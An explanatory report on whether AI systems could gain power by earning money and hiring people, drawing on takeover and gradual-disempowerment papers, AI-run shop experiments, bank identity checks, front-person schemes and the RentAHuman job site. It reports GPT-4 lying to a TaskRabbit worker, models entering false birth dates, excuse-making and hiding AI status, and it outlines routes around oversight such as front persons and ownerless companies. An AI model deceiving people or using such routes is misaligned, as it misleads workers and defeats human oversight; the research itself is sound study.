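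An AI that was short of computer chips might similarly hire people to maintain its servers, because controlling robots would use chips it needed for something else. But if it was short of energy, people would compete with it for what it needed most. Salib and Goldstein say it would then do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. The lawyer would never pay the accountant more than $500, and an AI that could do a job with 50 cents' worth of chips wouldn't pay a person more than 50 cents for it.

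In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. One of the paper's authors pointed to what economists call cost disease. As farms and factories became more productive in the 20th century, their products got cheaper and their share of the economy shrank, while the share of services that still needed human time grew. Human work could keep its value in a much richer economy in the same way, but only if AIs can't do that work cheaply.

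Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), tries to avoid this problem with an argument that doesn't depend on human labor staying useful. If AIs took everything people owned, each AI would risk having its own property taken next. Assadi compares this to Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth. The other 49 states could change the law to take it and would easily win a war over it, but taking it would destroy everyone's confidence in property. Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI dominates all the others, or if AIs coordinate so well that they don't need property law.

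AIs might also be able to take property only from humans without making other AIs feel unsafe. In the 1830s the US government forced the Cherokee off their land despite its treaties with them. Assadi thinks this hurt the US because it made other tribes less willing to trust American offers. But white Americans went on buying and selling land among themselves, which suggests that one group's property can stay secure even after another group's is taken.

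Even if peace lasts, its terms depend on each side's chance of winning a war. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40% from fighting. Both would prefer a peaceful split that gave them more than 40%. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 95%, they could expect 76% from war and people could expect 4%, so people would be better off accepting a peace that gave them only 5%.

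### Losing control without a crime

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over society even if no AI tried to take it. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also, less visibly, because these institutions need people's labor. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay workers, and governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

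If AI did the work that companies and governments now rely on people for, those institutions could thrive while ordinary people did badly. States that live on oil revenue already have less reason to listen to their citizens, and a state that lived on taxes from AI profits might behave similarly. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure in defense.

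Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder case, people live comfortably but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse case, AIs outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet their basic needs.

The paper focuses on AIs that replace people, but people hired by an AI could contribute to the same process. Suppose an AI runs a large company for its shareholders. Its lawyers challenge rules that slow it down, and its lobbyists remind politicians how many voters it employs, without bribing anyone. Its managers approve decisions they don't have time to check, and its guards keep protesters out of its data centers. Companies already pay people to do all of this. Looser rules then raise profits, which pay for more lawyers and lobbyists.

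*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs working alone. That mixed stage would keep some human checks in place. Kulveit and colleagues point out that police and soldiers can refuse orders, which limits how badly a government can treat people. A paid guard can also refuse and give up the salary, but a machine that replaced the guard might not refuse.

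The company in this example has *legal leverage*, which is influence it gains because people lawfully depend on its money. A secret plan with an illegal aim is more likely to fail as more people learn about it. A company that operates lawfully can hire 50,000 people without this risk, because they have no crime to report. Each employee adds a household that would lose income if the government shut the company down.

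Exposure also does less damage to legal leverage than to a criminal plot. Police can arrest the people involved in a plot that journalists uncover, but a company's hundreds of lobbyists can go back to work the day after a news report about them, even if it causes a scandal. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many actors. But an AI could build up legal leverage on purpose, perhaps to prepare for a later plot, and its hiring might look exactly the same as hiring without that aim.

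Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its wealth for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. But tobacco companies eventually faced heavy taxes, advertising bans and, in 1998, a settlement with US states worth more than $200 billion. Their money had long delayed these measures, but it did not give them permanent control. The voters, officials and lawyers who defeated them still had influence of their own, which Kulveit and colleagues fear AI would weaken.

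Later papers disagree about how likely people would be to regain control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. This objection is stronger if disempowerment takes decades, because wars, recessions and elections would have more chances to interrupt it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions, and counts disempowerment as permanent only if they also lose every realistic way to restore their influence. By that standard, shareholders who let an AI run their company haven't permanently lost control if they can still replace it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) argues that people could gradually lose this ability, because officials lose expertise each time a decision bypasses them. Eventually officials could still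 have the authority to overrule an AI but not know enough to do it.

Part of the disagreement with Barnett is about values. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), Barnett objects that people who discuss AI risk assume that preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal. Barnett has elsewhere imagined people living comfortably on their investments and government benefits while AIs earn most of the new income. That is close to the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which they consider an enormous loss even if nobody becomes poorer.

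### Whether owners and governments would allow it

AIs can't currently build up their own wealth in the way Barnett hopes, because the law treats them as property. As Salib and Goldstein explain, an owner can take whatever an AI earns, forbid it to make deals and delete it. They also doubt that companies would give their obsolete AIs bank accounts unless the law required it. Legislators would therefore have to grant AIs rights that reduce the value of the companies that own them, and those companies would have a strong reason to object.

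Gradual disempowerment doesn't require any such change. An AI that decides how a company spends its money has influence even if shareholders own every dollar. They can remove it, but they have little reason to while it makes them richer, and removing it could eventually ruin the company if nobody else knows how to run it.

Governments have restrained rich companies before. The US Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, when it dominated the American oil industry. Salib and Goldstein consider whether governments might tax AIs so heavily that their rights became worthless. They reply that few governments do this to foreign companies, which can't vote either, because it would destroy the benefits of doing business with them. But a government that depended on AI profits for much of its budget would have the same reason not to restrain AIs at all, so the dependence that made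 AIs' property safe enough for peaceful trade would also make it harder for people to take back control.

Salib and Goldstein would limit this danger by attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs from spending money on weapons or political influence, or from improving their own abilities without human oversight, and could require them to report how they use their computing power. A ban on political spending by AIs would stop an AI from hiring a lobbyist directly, but it would have to be much broader to stop human shareholders, suppliers and employees from lobbying for the AI that pays them.

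## Whether an AI can earn, hold and spend money

People who fear that an AI would gain power by hiring people and people who hope it would trade peacefully both assume that it could get money. AI agents can already run small businesses, but nearly all the agents in public tests have lost money. People or companies supplied the accounts the agents used.

### What AI agents have earned

In 2025 Anthropic put its AI model Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes below cost. After the first phase, Anthropic wrote that "we would not hire Claudius". By December, newer models, better tools and an instruction to research prices before quoting them had largely ended the loss-making weeks.

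Anthropic never gave Claudius a way to make payments, so it had to check with a human before each purchase. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and resolved its problems with customers. Andon Labs, the startup that built the shop's equipment, had similar machines in several offices. Its staff would restock a machine for a fee when the AI asked, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

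In April 2026 Andon Labs leased a shop in San Francisco and gave an AI called Luna $100,000 to run it. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reported that month that the shop had lost $13,000 and was paying its staff $22 to $24 an hour. By September $60,000 was left, according to a reporter whose visit is described in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Sales were far below the cost of running the AI. Humans still had to approve its decisions, and one clerk said, "It's almost like I'm running the store."

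Andon Labs also had an AI called Mona run a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported that the café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks. But AP later found that less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, though much had gone on one-time setup costs. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) mentions an Andon Labs employee who handles the register and the technical side but rarely comes by. In November the café was still unprofitable. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days and that on many days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

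AI-run online businesses haven't done better, even though they avoid rent and wages. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, released in December 2026, leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each started five real businesses. All 15 lost money, $2,742 in total, not counting the cost of running the models. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, and that together they made 12 sales worth $825.91. OpenAI's model sold nothing but lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent little.

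A test with no rules against contacting strangers had worse results. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven agents $300 each and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. No customer paid them anything, and the models cost about $2,800 to run. Two of the agents sent invoices totaling $12,431 to strangers who hadn't ordered anything, and the researchers voided all of them.

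Three days is too short to judge a business, since most human founders would earn nothing in that time either. The models are also improving quickly. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates running a vending business for a year, the best model finished with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs expects its store and café to become profitable eventually, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese account of the company's plans. The company began these tests because it worried that an AI with bad goals might earn money and use it to pursue those goals.

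Shops may also be a poor test of what an AI could earn. Companies already pay for AI that writes software, but the money goes to the AI's developer. An AI that could collect a programmer's wage for itself would earn much more than one running a shop. The tests therefore show that current agents are bad at starting businesses, but they don't show that agents can't earn money in other ways.

Some AI agents have held larger sums in cryptocurrency. The chatbot Truth Terminal got its money mostly from strangers, who sent it a joke currency that it had promoted online. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the money. Trading has been less profitable. In late 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency, and only two made a profit. OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than 60%.

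An AI that holds money can also lose it to a persuasive human. In November 2024, developers told an agent called Freysa never to release the money in its wallet, then charged the public to try to persuade it to do so. The 482nd message succeeded, and its sender won about $47,000.

### How identity checks apply to an AI

An AI that earns money still needs somewhere to keep it. Banks have to run know-your-customer checks, which usually have five steps.

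Banks in the United States have to collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. An AI has no date of birth, so it would have to lie or use someone else's. Faisal reports that in the December business test, Google's model twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Anthropic's model refused to, calling it "a false statement about identity".

The bank then checks the answers against a passport or an independent database. In a simulation in Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), an AI assistant couldn't complete a bank's identity checks for its user and invented reasons why. The result suggests that some models would lie at this step, but a bank doesn't have to open an account for an applicant it can't verify, even if the excuse is convincing.

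Opening a company bank account requires a registered company, and some countries verify people's identity when they register one. Since November 2025, new company directors in Britain have had to verify their identity with the government's company register. Every British company must also have at least one human director. Most US states check much less at registration, so banks have to do more of the identity checking.

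The third step is to find the person in control. US banks generally have to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company, plus one individual with significant responsibility for managing it. The second requirement matters more for an AI, because it applies even if nobody owns 25%. A company also needs a tax number to employ people in the US, and to get one it has to name a "responsible party", normally a human with a taxpayer number who controls the company's funds.

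Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Andon Labs is the legal employer of the workers its AIs hire. When the AI Luna recommended dismissing a clerk who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Another AI, Claudius, once tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until an employee told it that it had no authority to hire anyone.

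These rules establish who has formal control. If a director approves everything an AI suggests, the bank will correctly record the director's name without knowing that the AI is in effect making the decisions.

After opening the account, the bank monitors it by comparing payments with what the customer said the account was for. A candle shop that suddenly pays 300 strangers in 12 countries would look odd. But most alerts are false alarms, because a bank has far more innocent customers than guilty ones. Suppose AIs secretly control ten of a bank's million accounts. If the bank's software flags 90% of those ten and 0.5% of the others, it will flag nine AI-controlled accounts and about 5,000 innocent customers' accounts. Investigators would have to check more than 500 accounts for each AI-controlled one they found.

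As the last step, a bank that suspects a crime has to report it to the authorities, usually without telling the customer. US banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year, so most can't have led to a detailed investigation. A report can still become useful later, when the police have a suspect and want to know whom that person paid.

Gig platforms often add their own checks, but they also rely on banks' checks because they need a card or account to charge. An AI with no bank account would therefore struggle to open a hiring account in its own name, even on a platform that allowed AI customers.

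### Turning cryptocurrency into cash

Cryptocurrency is the main exception, because software can hold it without a bank. Some hired people would accept it as payment, but landlords, shops and tax offices mostly want ordinary money. Licensed exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into cash must follow the same five steps as banks. If an AI pays someone in cryptocurrency, the exchange usually checks the person who converts it into cash.

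*Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a 2026 paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, describes two cases in which analysts traced payments for Russian sabotage operations in Europe. In one, a Canadian teenager received about $600 in Bitcoin for reconnaissance in Poland. Analysts followed the payment back several steps but couldn't identify the person who sent it. In the other, three saboteurs received about $1,000 each in a digital currency tied to the dollar. All three payments came from one wallet, and analysts traced the money back to a single earlier source, probably a currency broker in Ukraine.

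The payers in both cases used simple methods and still managed to pay people for sabotage. But the second case shows the danger of paying many people from one source, because investigators who find one payment can find the rest. RUSI suggests that investigators could use such patterns to identify saboteurs as the payments happen. At present, they usually discover the wallets only after an arrest.

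RUSI found the weakest checks at small businesses that exchange cryptocurrency for cash, many of which ask for little or no identification. Its workshop participants thought that enforcing the existing rules at these businesses would significantly constrain saboteurs and the people who pay them. An AI that used the same businesses would presumably face the same limits, however much cryptocurrency it earned.

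### Payment systems built for AI agents

Since 2025, payment companies have been making it easier for AI agents to spend money with permission. Most of their systems begin with a customer who has already passed a bank's checks.

| System | Launched | How the agent pays | Who answers for the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastercard Agent Pay and Visa Intelligent Commerce | April 2025 | With a digital token linked to a person's card | The cardholder, with the usual right to dispute a payment |
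| Coinbase's x402 | May 2025 | Directly from a cryptocurrency wallet | Whoever controls the wallet; refunds depend on the seller |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | September 2025 | With a signed record of what the user authorized | The record helps the bank and seller decide who was at fault |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | September 2025 | With a token limited to one seller and a maximum amount | The buyer approves the purchase; the seller handles refunds |

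In February 2026 Coinbase added cryptocurrency wallets designed for AI agents, with spending limits the owner can set. In September Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the system its own AI-run businesses use, which gives agents access to email, phones and banking.

These systems don't make an AI legally responsible for anything. Nearly every US state has adopted a law under which software can form a contract even if no human reviews it. The contract binds the person or company using the software, so the user owes any debts the AI takes on.

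It is less clear what happens when an agent does something its user didn't want. Suppose someone tells an agent to spend up to $100 on shoes and it buys a $400 watch. With Google's system, the signed record would show that the agent had exceeded its instructions, which should help the user get the money back. If the instruction had been "buy whatever you think I need", the same record would help the seller contest a refund.

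An AI agent with a spending limit of $50 a week has very little power to hire people. But if its owner sets a high limit and never reads the statements, the AI controls the money in practice. Nothing in the payment system would look wrong, because the owner authorized the spending, so a trusting owner may be more useful to an AI that wanted to pay people than a bank account of its own.

### Companies that software could control

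An AI could avoid depending on an owner by controlling a company that has no owner. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that this might already be legal in the United States.

Bayern's argument concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, which can own property, sign contracts and sue. Its owners, called members, can decide how to run it in a private contract called an operating agreement. Bayern argued that a founder could write an agreement committing the company to do whatever a piece of software decided, and then give up membership. The company would still exist as a legal person, but no human would own it, and the software would control it without becoming a legal person itself.

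The obvious difficulty is that a model law used by many states dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can replace.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies under software control would be especially good at crime, because nobody can imprison software and it can copy itself. He also doubted that governments would ban them. States and countries compete for the fees that companies pay to register, so one that imposed strict rules might lose business to others.

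Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern had misread the law and that courts would be unlikely to accept a company with no members. This seems plausible, since judges rarely welcome a reading that creates something legislators never considered. Legislators could also settle the matter by making the 90-day rule mandatory. Wyoming passed a law in 2021 that lets blockchain programs help manage an LLC, but the LLC still has members.

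Even if Bayern is right about company law, the bank will still ask which human manages the company. A company with no members and no human manager could not truthfully name one, so it might exist legally but be unable to open an account. It could hold cryptocurrency but would have the usual trouble spending it.

The company's one real advantage would be that it could sue people who took its money and did no work. But it would need to hire a lawyer and answer questions in court about who was giving the instructions, which would be awkward for an AI that wanted to stay hidden. An AI with nothing to hide could more easily work for an ordinary company whose owners follow its advice, as Andon Labs' agents already do.

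### What front persons have cost

An AI would need a front person to get a bank account without its owner's knowledge. The best evidence on how well this works comes from US prosecutions over North Korean remote workers, who get jobs at American companies under other people's names and send most of their wages home.

In November 2025 three American men pleaded guilty to letting such workers use their identities. According to the US Justice Department, companies paid about $1.28 million in salaries under this arrangement between September 2019 and November 2022. One man, who was then in the US Army, received at least $51,397. The other two received at least $3,450 and $4,500. Together these amounts are less than 5% of the salaries.

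Larger schemes have needed more help. Christina Chapman, who lived in Arizona, helped North Korean workers for about three years. They used the stolen identities of 68 Americans to get jobs at 309 US companies, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

In another case, people in the United States set up companies and bank accounts for the workers, which is closer to what an AI would need. The scheme ran from about 2021 until October 2024 and earned more than $5 million from over 100 companies. At least six people in the US shared at least $696,000, or about 14% of the total.

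The Justice Department's announcements give more detail about how the schemes ended than about what first raised suspicion. FBI agents searched Chapman's home in October 2023 and found more than 90 laptops. A year later, in the case involving the companies, searches at eight locations in three states turned up more than 70 laptops. In a separate Georgia case, prosecutors say North Korean workers stole more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency from two employers, one of which confronted a worker after noticing that its money was gone.

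These cases suggest that some people will lend their names for a few thousand dollars, and that identity checks can fail for years. They can't show how often front persons succeed, because undiscovered schemes and rejected job applications don't lead to prosecutions. The North Korean scheme also had a government behind it and human workers who could appear in job interviews.

An AI could also lose its money to the front person, who would usually be the legal owner of the money in the account and could withdraw it all and disappear. The front person could also use their hold-up power, the ability to demand a high price because a plan fails without them. An AI that had saved $100,000 in someone else's name might have to pay much more than $4,500 to keep that person cooperative.

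## Whether people will work for a software employer

An AI that could spend money would still need people willing to accept it. Hundreds of thousands of people have signed up to a website that offers jobs from AI agents, though few seem to have found work there. An AI has hired and managed staff at a real shop, but the staff work for an ordinary company that guarantees their pay.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

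The best-known early case comes from a safety test that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran on GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. GPT-4 messaged a worker on the gig platform TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had told GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It replied to the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

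GPT-4 had more human help than many retellings suggest. A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model. GPT-4 couldn't be a party to a contract, so the worker's customer was the researcher or the center. TaskRabbit treats its workers as self-employed, so the worker had no employer.

The test showed that an AI could get help by lying about what it was, but nobody knows whether the worker would have refused if the AI had told the truth.

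### A website where AI agents hire people

RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, openly advertises AI employers. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described some of the first offers, including $100 to stand in a crowded place with a sign saying an AI had paid for it. An AI agent can search the site's list of people or post a job and wait for applications. The worker sends proof of the work, often a photo, and the site releases the payment from escrow.

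*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analyzed the 303 job posts that were public on the site on February 20. Two joke offers of about $1 million aside, pay ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25. The site promotes itself for physical work, but more than 90% of the posts allowed people to work remotely.

One post can advertise places for many workers, and the 303 posts had 12,049 places in total. The paper gives two totals for applications, 50,953 in the text and 29,953 in a table. The lower total is more likely to be right, because it equals the sum of the table's rows and fits the number of views. Even the lower total is about 100 applications per post.

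Very few of these people got work. In the same table, workers had filled 0.8% of the places. The text says 97.4% of posts had at least one worker, which can't be true, since 168 of the 303 posts were still open and posters had canceled another 50. The 97.4% probably came from dividing 295 by 303, because the paper also gives 295 as the number of workers hired. If 295 people were hired, they filled 2.4% of the places. Either way, there were at least 100 applications for every person hired.

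### Who was posting the jobs

RentAHuman gives each poster a code that shows how the post reached the site. Of the 303 posts, 204 came through the ordinary website. The other 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, which are connections built for software. Posters sent 52 of these through a programming interface and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools.

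A job posted by software doesn't prove that an AI decided to hire anyone. A person can write a short script that posts jobs, or tell an AI assistant exactly what to post. Mehta and Deshkumar found many signs of automation, but a script with no AI could produce them. One account posted 20 jobs under three different names, typically 28 seconds apart. Another poster asked workers to phone a public library, check its opening hours and submit the answer to a web address where software would collect it.

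Software can also post through the ordinary website, so the true share of automated posts could be higher than 32.7%. Even so, an AI could have acted alone in a much smaller share of posts.

Workers couldn't reliably tell whether a person or software was hiring them. The site labeled the poster "human" in 300 of the 303 posts, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. People who viewed the programmatic posts applied 4.8% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the other posts. Because of the labels, these similar rates don't show that people are indifferent to working for software.

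A better sign is that people applied even when the poster seemed to be an AI. One post offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body." It got 31 applications, slightly more than the median post. But everyone on the site had signed up knowing that it promised AI employers, so they didn't mind the idea, and the study can't show how many other people would.

### Suspicious jobs and simple filters

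Two researchers independently judged whether each of the 303 posts raised a security concern, and they disagreed on 24. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.86. They then sorted the posts that raised a concern into six classes, with a kappa of 0.81.

| Type of abuse | Posts | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
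| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance and checking facts | 12 | $10 | Taking photos that record their location |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with places for 500 people |
| Getting around login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through the poster's link |

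The largest class is also the least alarming. It includes the calls to the library and a request to bring someone a cold soft drink at a particular door in Barcelona, which the researchers classed as suspicious. They worried that someone could use the same method to watch a person or a building. The concern is reasonable, but the posts show that people were testing the method, mostly on harmless tasks.

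People also applied to much more worrying posts. One request to open email accounts got 87 applications, and the request for help with passcodes got 79. An application doesn't prove that someone would have done the job, and some applicants may not have realized what it was for.

The $25 per worker that the paper gives as the median price for all six kinds of abuse is the median for every post on the site. Four of the six kinds had a lower median.

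Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple screening rules. One flagged posts that moved payment or conversation to another service, and another flagged posts that offered low pay and many places. Together, the rules flagged 52 posts. The researchers considered 51 of them suspicious and one a false alarm. The six classes contain only 35 posts, and they don't explain the difference.

The rules would probably do worse on new posts, because the researchers wrote them after reading and labeling these 303. They then used the rules to settle two borderline cases, which they counted as abuse. A careful poster could also avoid most of the rules by changing the wording. But RentAHuman seems to have had no screening at the time, and some posts openly asked for dozens of fake accounts. Even a basic filter would have made those posters work harder.

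### How many people got paid

In early December 2026, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* listed more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries. It didn't show how many jobs people had completed.

*At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reported that more than 590,000 workers were competing for 11,300 jobs. It also reported that Patricia Tani, one of the site's two founders, said in March that people had completed at least 5,500. The 11,300 is probably the number of places for workers rather than the number of posts, because on the day of Mehta and Deshkumar's study the homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties", exactly the number of places in the 303 posts.

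The German newspaper *Die Zeit* found far less activity. According to *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a summary by Artificial Studio, which sells AI tools, the researcher Christopher Helm discovered that anyone could download the site's internal data. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles he collected in February were duplicates, and every profile showed zero bookings.

The bookings column may have missed people who got work by applying to job posts, which RentAHuman handles separately from direct bookings. But Helm also contacted hundreds of users, including some who paid $10 a month for a verified profile, and none had ever received a job.

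Those subscriptions may have been a large part of the company's early income. In *RentAHuman*, the company's profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator, co-founder Alexander Liteplo says it reached $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. About 2,000 subscriptions would bring in that much. Commissions on completed jobs would not normally count as recurring revenue, so the site may at first have earned more from people looking for work than from the people hiring them.

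Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, spent two days trying to work on the site. No AI agent contacted him, even when he charged $5 an hour, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He applied to listen to a podcast and post about it for $10, but got no reply. Another agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then an email. Every job he tried turned out to be advertising for an AI startup, and he earned nothing.

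Rogers concluded that human founders were closely directing some of the supposedly independent agents. A bot called Memeothy had reportedly hired several people through the site, but *Die Zeit* found that three people who said it had hired them admitted contacting it first and making their deals on X. Futurism also described human handlers behind an agent called Lobsty Klawfman. It said that holding signs in public had become the site's standard job.

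One of the two researchers, Mehta and Deshkumar, also tried a job, following an Instagram page as the post asked and sending a screenshot with the application. The poster never accepted the application or paid, but still got the new follower. The researchers suspect that this happens often, because 35 of the 37 posts that posters had marked as completed listed no workers hired. Some of those posters may have given up and closed the job.

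RentAHuman was weeks old when most of this happened, and it may have improved. The company says it now arranges work such as recording household chores to train robots, and it has helped run an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. Much of this demand comes from AI and robotics companies, where human managers presumably decide what to buy.

Many people were willing to try. They applied to work for strangers for small sums, with little evidence that anyone would pay them. But creating a profile takes a few minutes, so 787,000 profiles don't represent 787,000 people ready to work. An AI that offered real money for legal jobs would probably get plenty of applicants. It's harder to tell whether it could get them to do the work well, because so few people on the site have had the chance to do any.

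### Shops with an AI manager

Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco gives better evidence of how people behave after an AI has hired them. Luna, the AI in charge, posted the job listings and interviewed applicants. According to RetailWire, the interviews lasted five to 15 minutes, Luna did most of the talking, and about half the applicants got offers.

Luna didn't tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It reasoned that saying so in the job listing would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". If Luna was right, some people who are willing to work in a shop would avoid one with an AI manager.

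Felix Johnson, one of the people it hired, told Moneywise that he had been wary because of AI job scams. He came away from the interview "quite impressed, a little jarred and very surprised", and took the job. Another employee, who had worked there part-time since the shop opened in April, told Pirate Wires it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity".

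Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the AI manager, Luna, gave warnings and extra training to a clerk who kept arriving late. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had forgotten it, and it fired the clerk only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would have fired the clerk much sooner.

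Luna was using Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, but a photograph published in December with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows it running on Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model that may be less forgetful. Staff might also like a stricter manager less.

Mona, the AI manager of the company's café in Stockholm, handled recruitment from the advertisement to the job offer, according to Fortune (2026). The baristas then spent some of their time correcting it. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

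These people didn't have to trust an AI to pay them, because Andon Labs legally employs them, guarantees their wages and gives them the usual legal protections. The company says nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. Under the earlier condition for accepting an offer, their chance of getting paid is close to 100%, and the work is legal and pleasant enough.

Andon Labs' shops show that people will take orders from software when a company stands behind it, which is easier to accept than software with nobody behind it. An AI could get the same advantage by running an ordinary company for its owners, but not if it hired people from an anonymous account.

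### Whom the worker can hold responsible

Luna's staff could claim unpaid wages from Andon Labs, but a worker on RentAHuman might not know whom to ask. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, names the AI agent's developer, the platform and the company that owns the account as possible parties to the contract.

In most US states, whoever was using the software owes the worker the money, but the worker still has to find them. Posters on RentAHuman can change their display names, and few people would pay a lawyer to trace someone who owed them $25.

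The worker's legal status also matters, because US employees are generally entitled to a minimum wage and to compensation for injuries at work, whoever was at fault, while independent contractors normally get neither. Gig platforms' contracts usually classify workers as contractors. For example, the *Participation Agreement* for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that offered small online jobs, stated that workers were employees of neither Amazon nor the people who posted tasks. Amazon decided to close the site in 2026.

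Courts sometimes disregard such terms. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber closely controlled their work. According to the JURIST commentary, an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026.

According to the commentary, detailed instructions from an AI would strengthen a worker's claim to be an employee. This is plausible for someone who takes orders from the same AI every week, but less so for someone who runs a single errand, since customers also give self-employed couriers an exact address and time.

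Mixon (2026), in *AI is hiring*, asks who the employer would be if a gig worker broke an ankle while photographing warehouse equipment for an AI. An employee could usually claim on the employer's insurance, but a contractor would probably have to show that someone, such as the warehouse owner or the person who set up the agent, had been careless. Workers who knowingly commit a crime for a software employer can still face prosecution.

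A worker would have the most trouble getting paid if an AI hired them without its owner's permission. The owner could argue that they had never agreed to hire anyone, and a court would have to decide whether their software's actions bound them anyway. If the AI had copied itself to a server that no identifiable person controlled, there might be nobody to sue. The worker could then collect only money already in escrow, and only if the platform decided to release it.

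## Getting work done as ordered when the hirer cannot sue

An anonymous hirer and the people it hires can't sue each other. The hirer therefore has to arrange the job so that workers gain more by doing it than by faking it, and convince them that they will be paid.

Economists worked out the theory behind both problems decades ago. Illegal online markets have since provided a test of it, because their users trade for years without being able to go to court.

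### Hidden effort and hidden quality

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analyzed a job in which the employer can see the result but not how hard the worker tried. In his main example, a repairman's careful work makes a machine run longer on average, but luck matters too, so a breakdown doesn't prove that he was lazy.

A repairman paid a fixed fee has no financial reason to take care. Paying him according to how long the machine runs gives him one, but he then loses money whenever he is unlucky, and most people want extra pay for taking that risk. The best contract is a compromise between the two. With the numbers Holmstrom chose, the repairman puts in half as much effort as he would if the owner could watch him.

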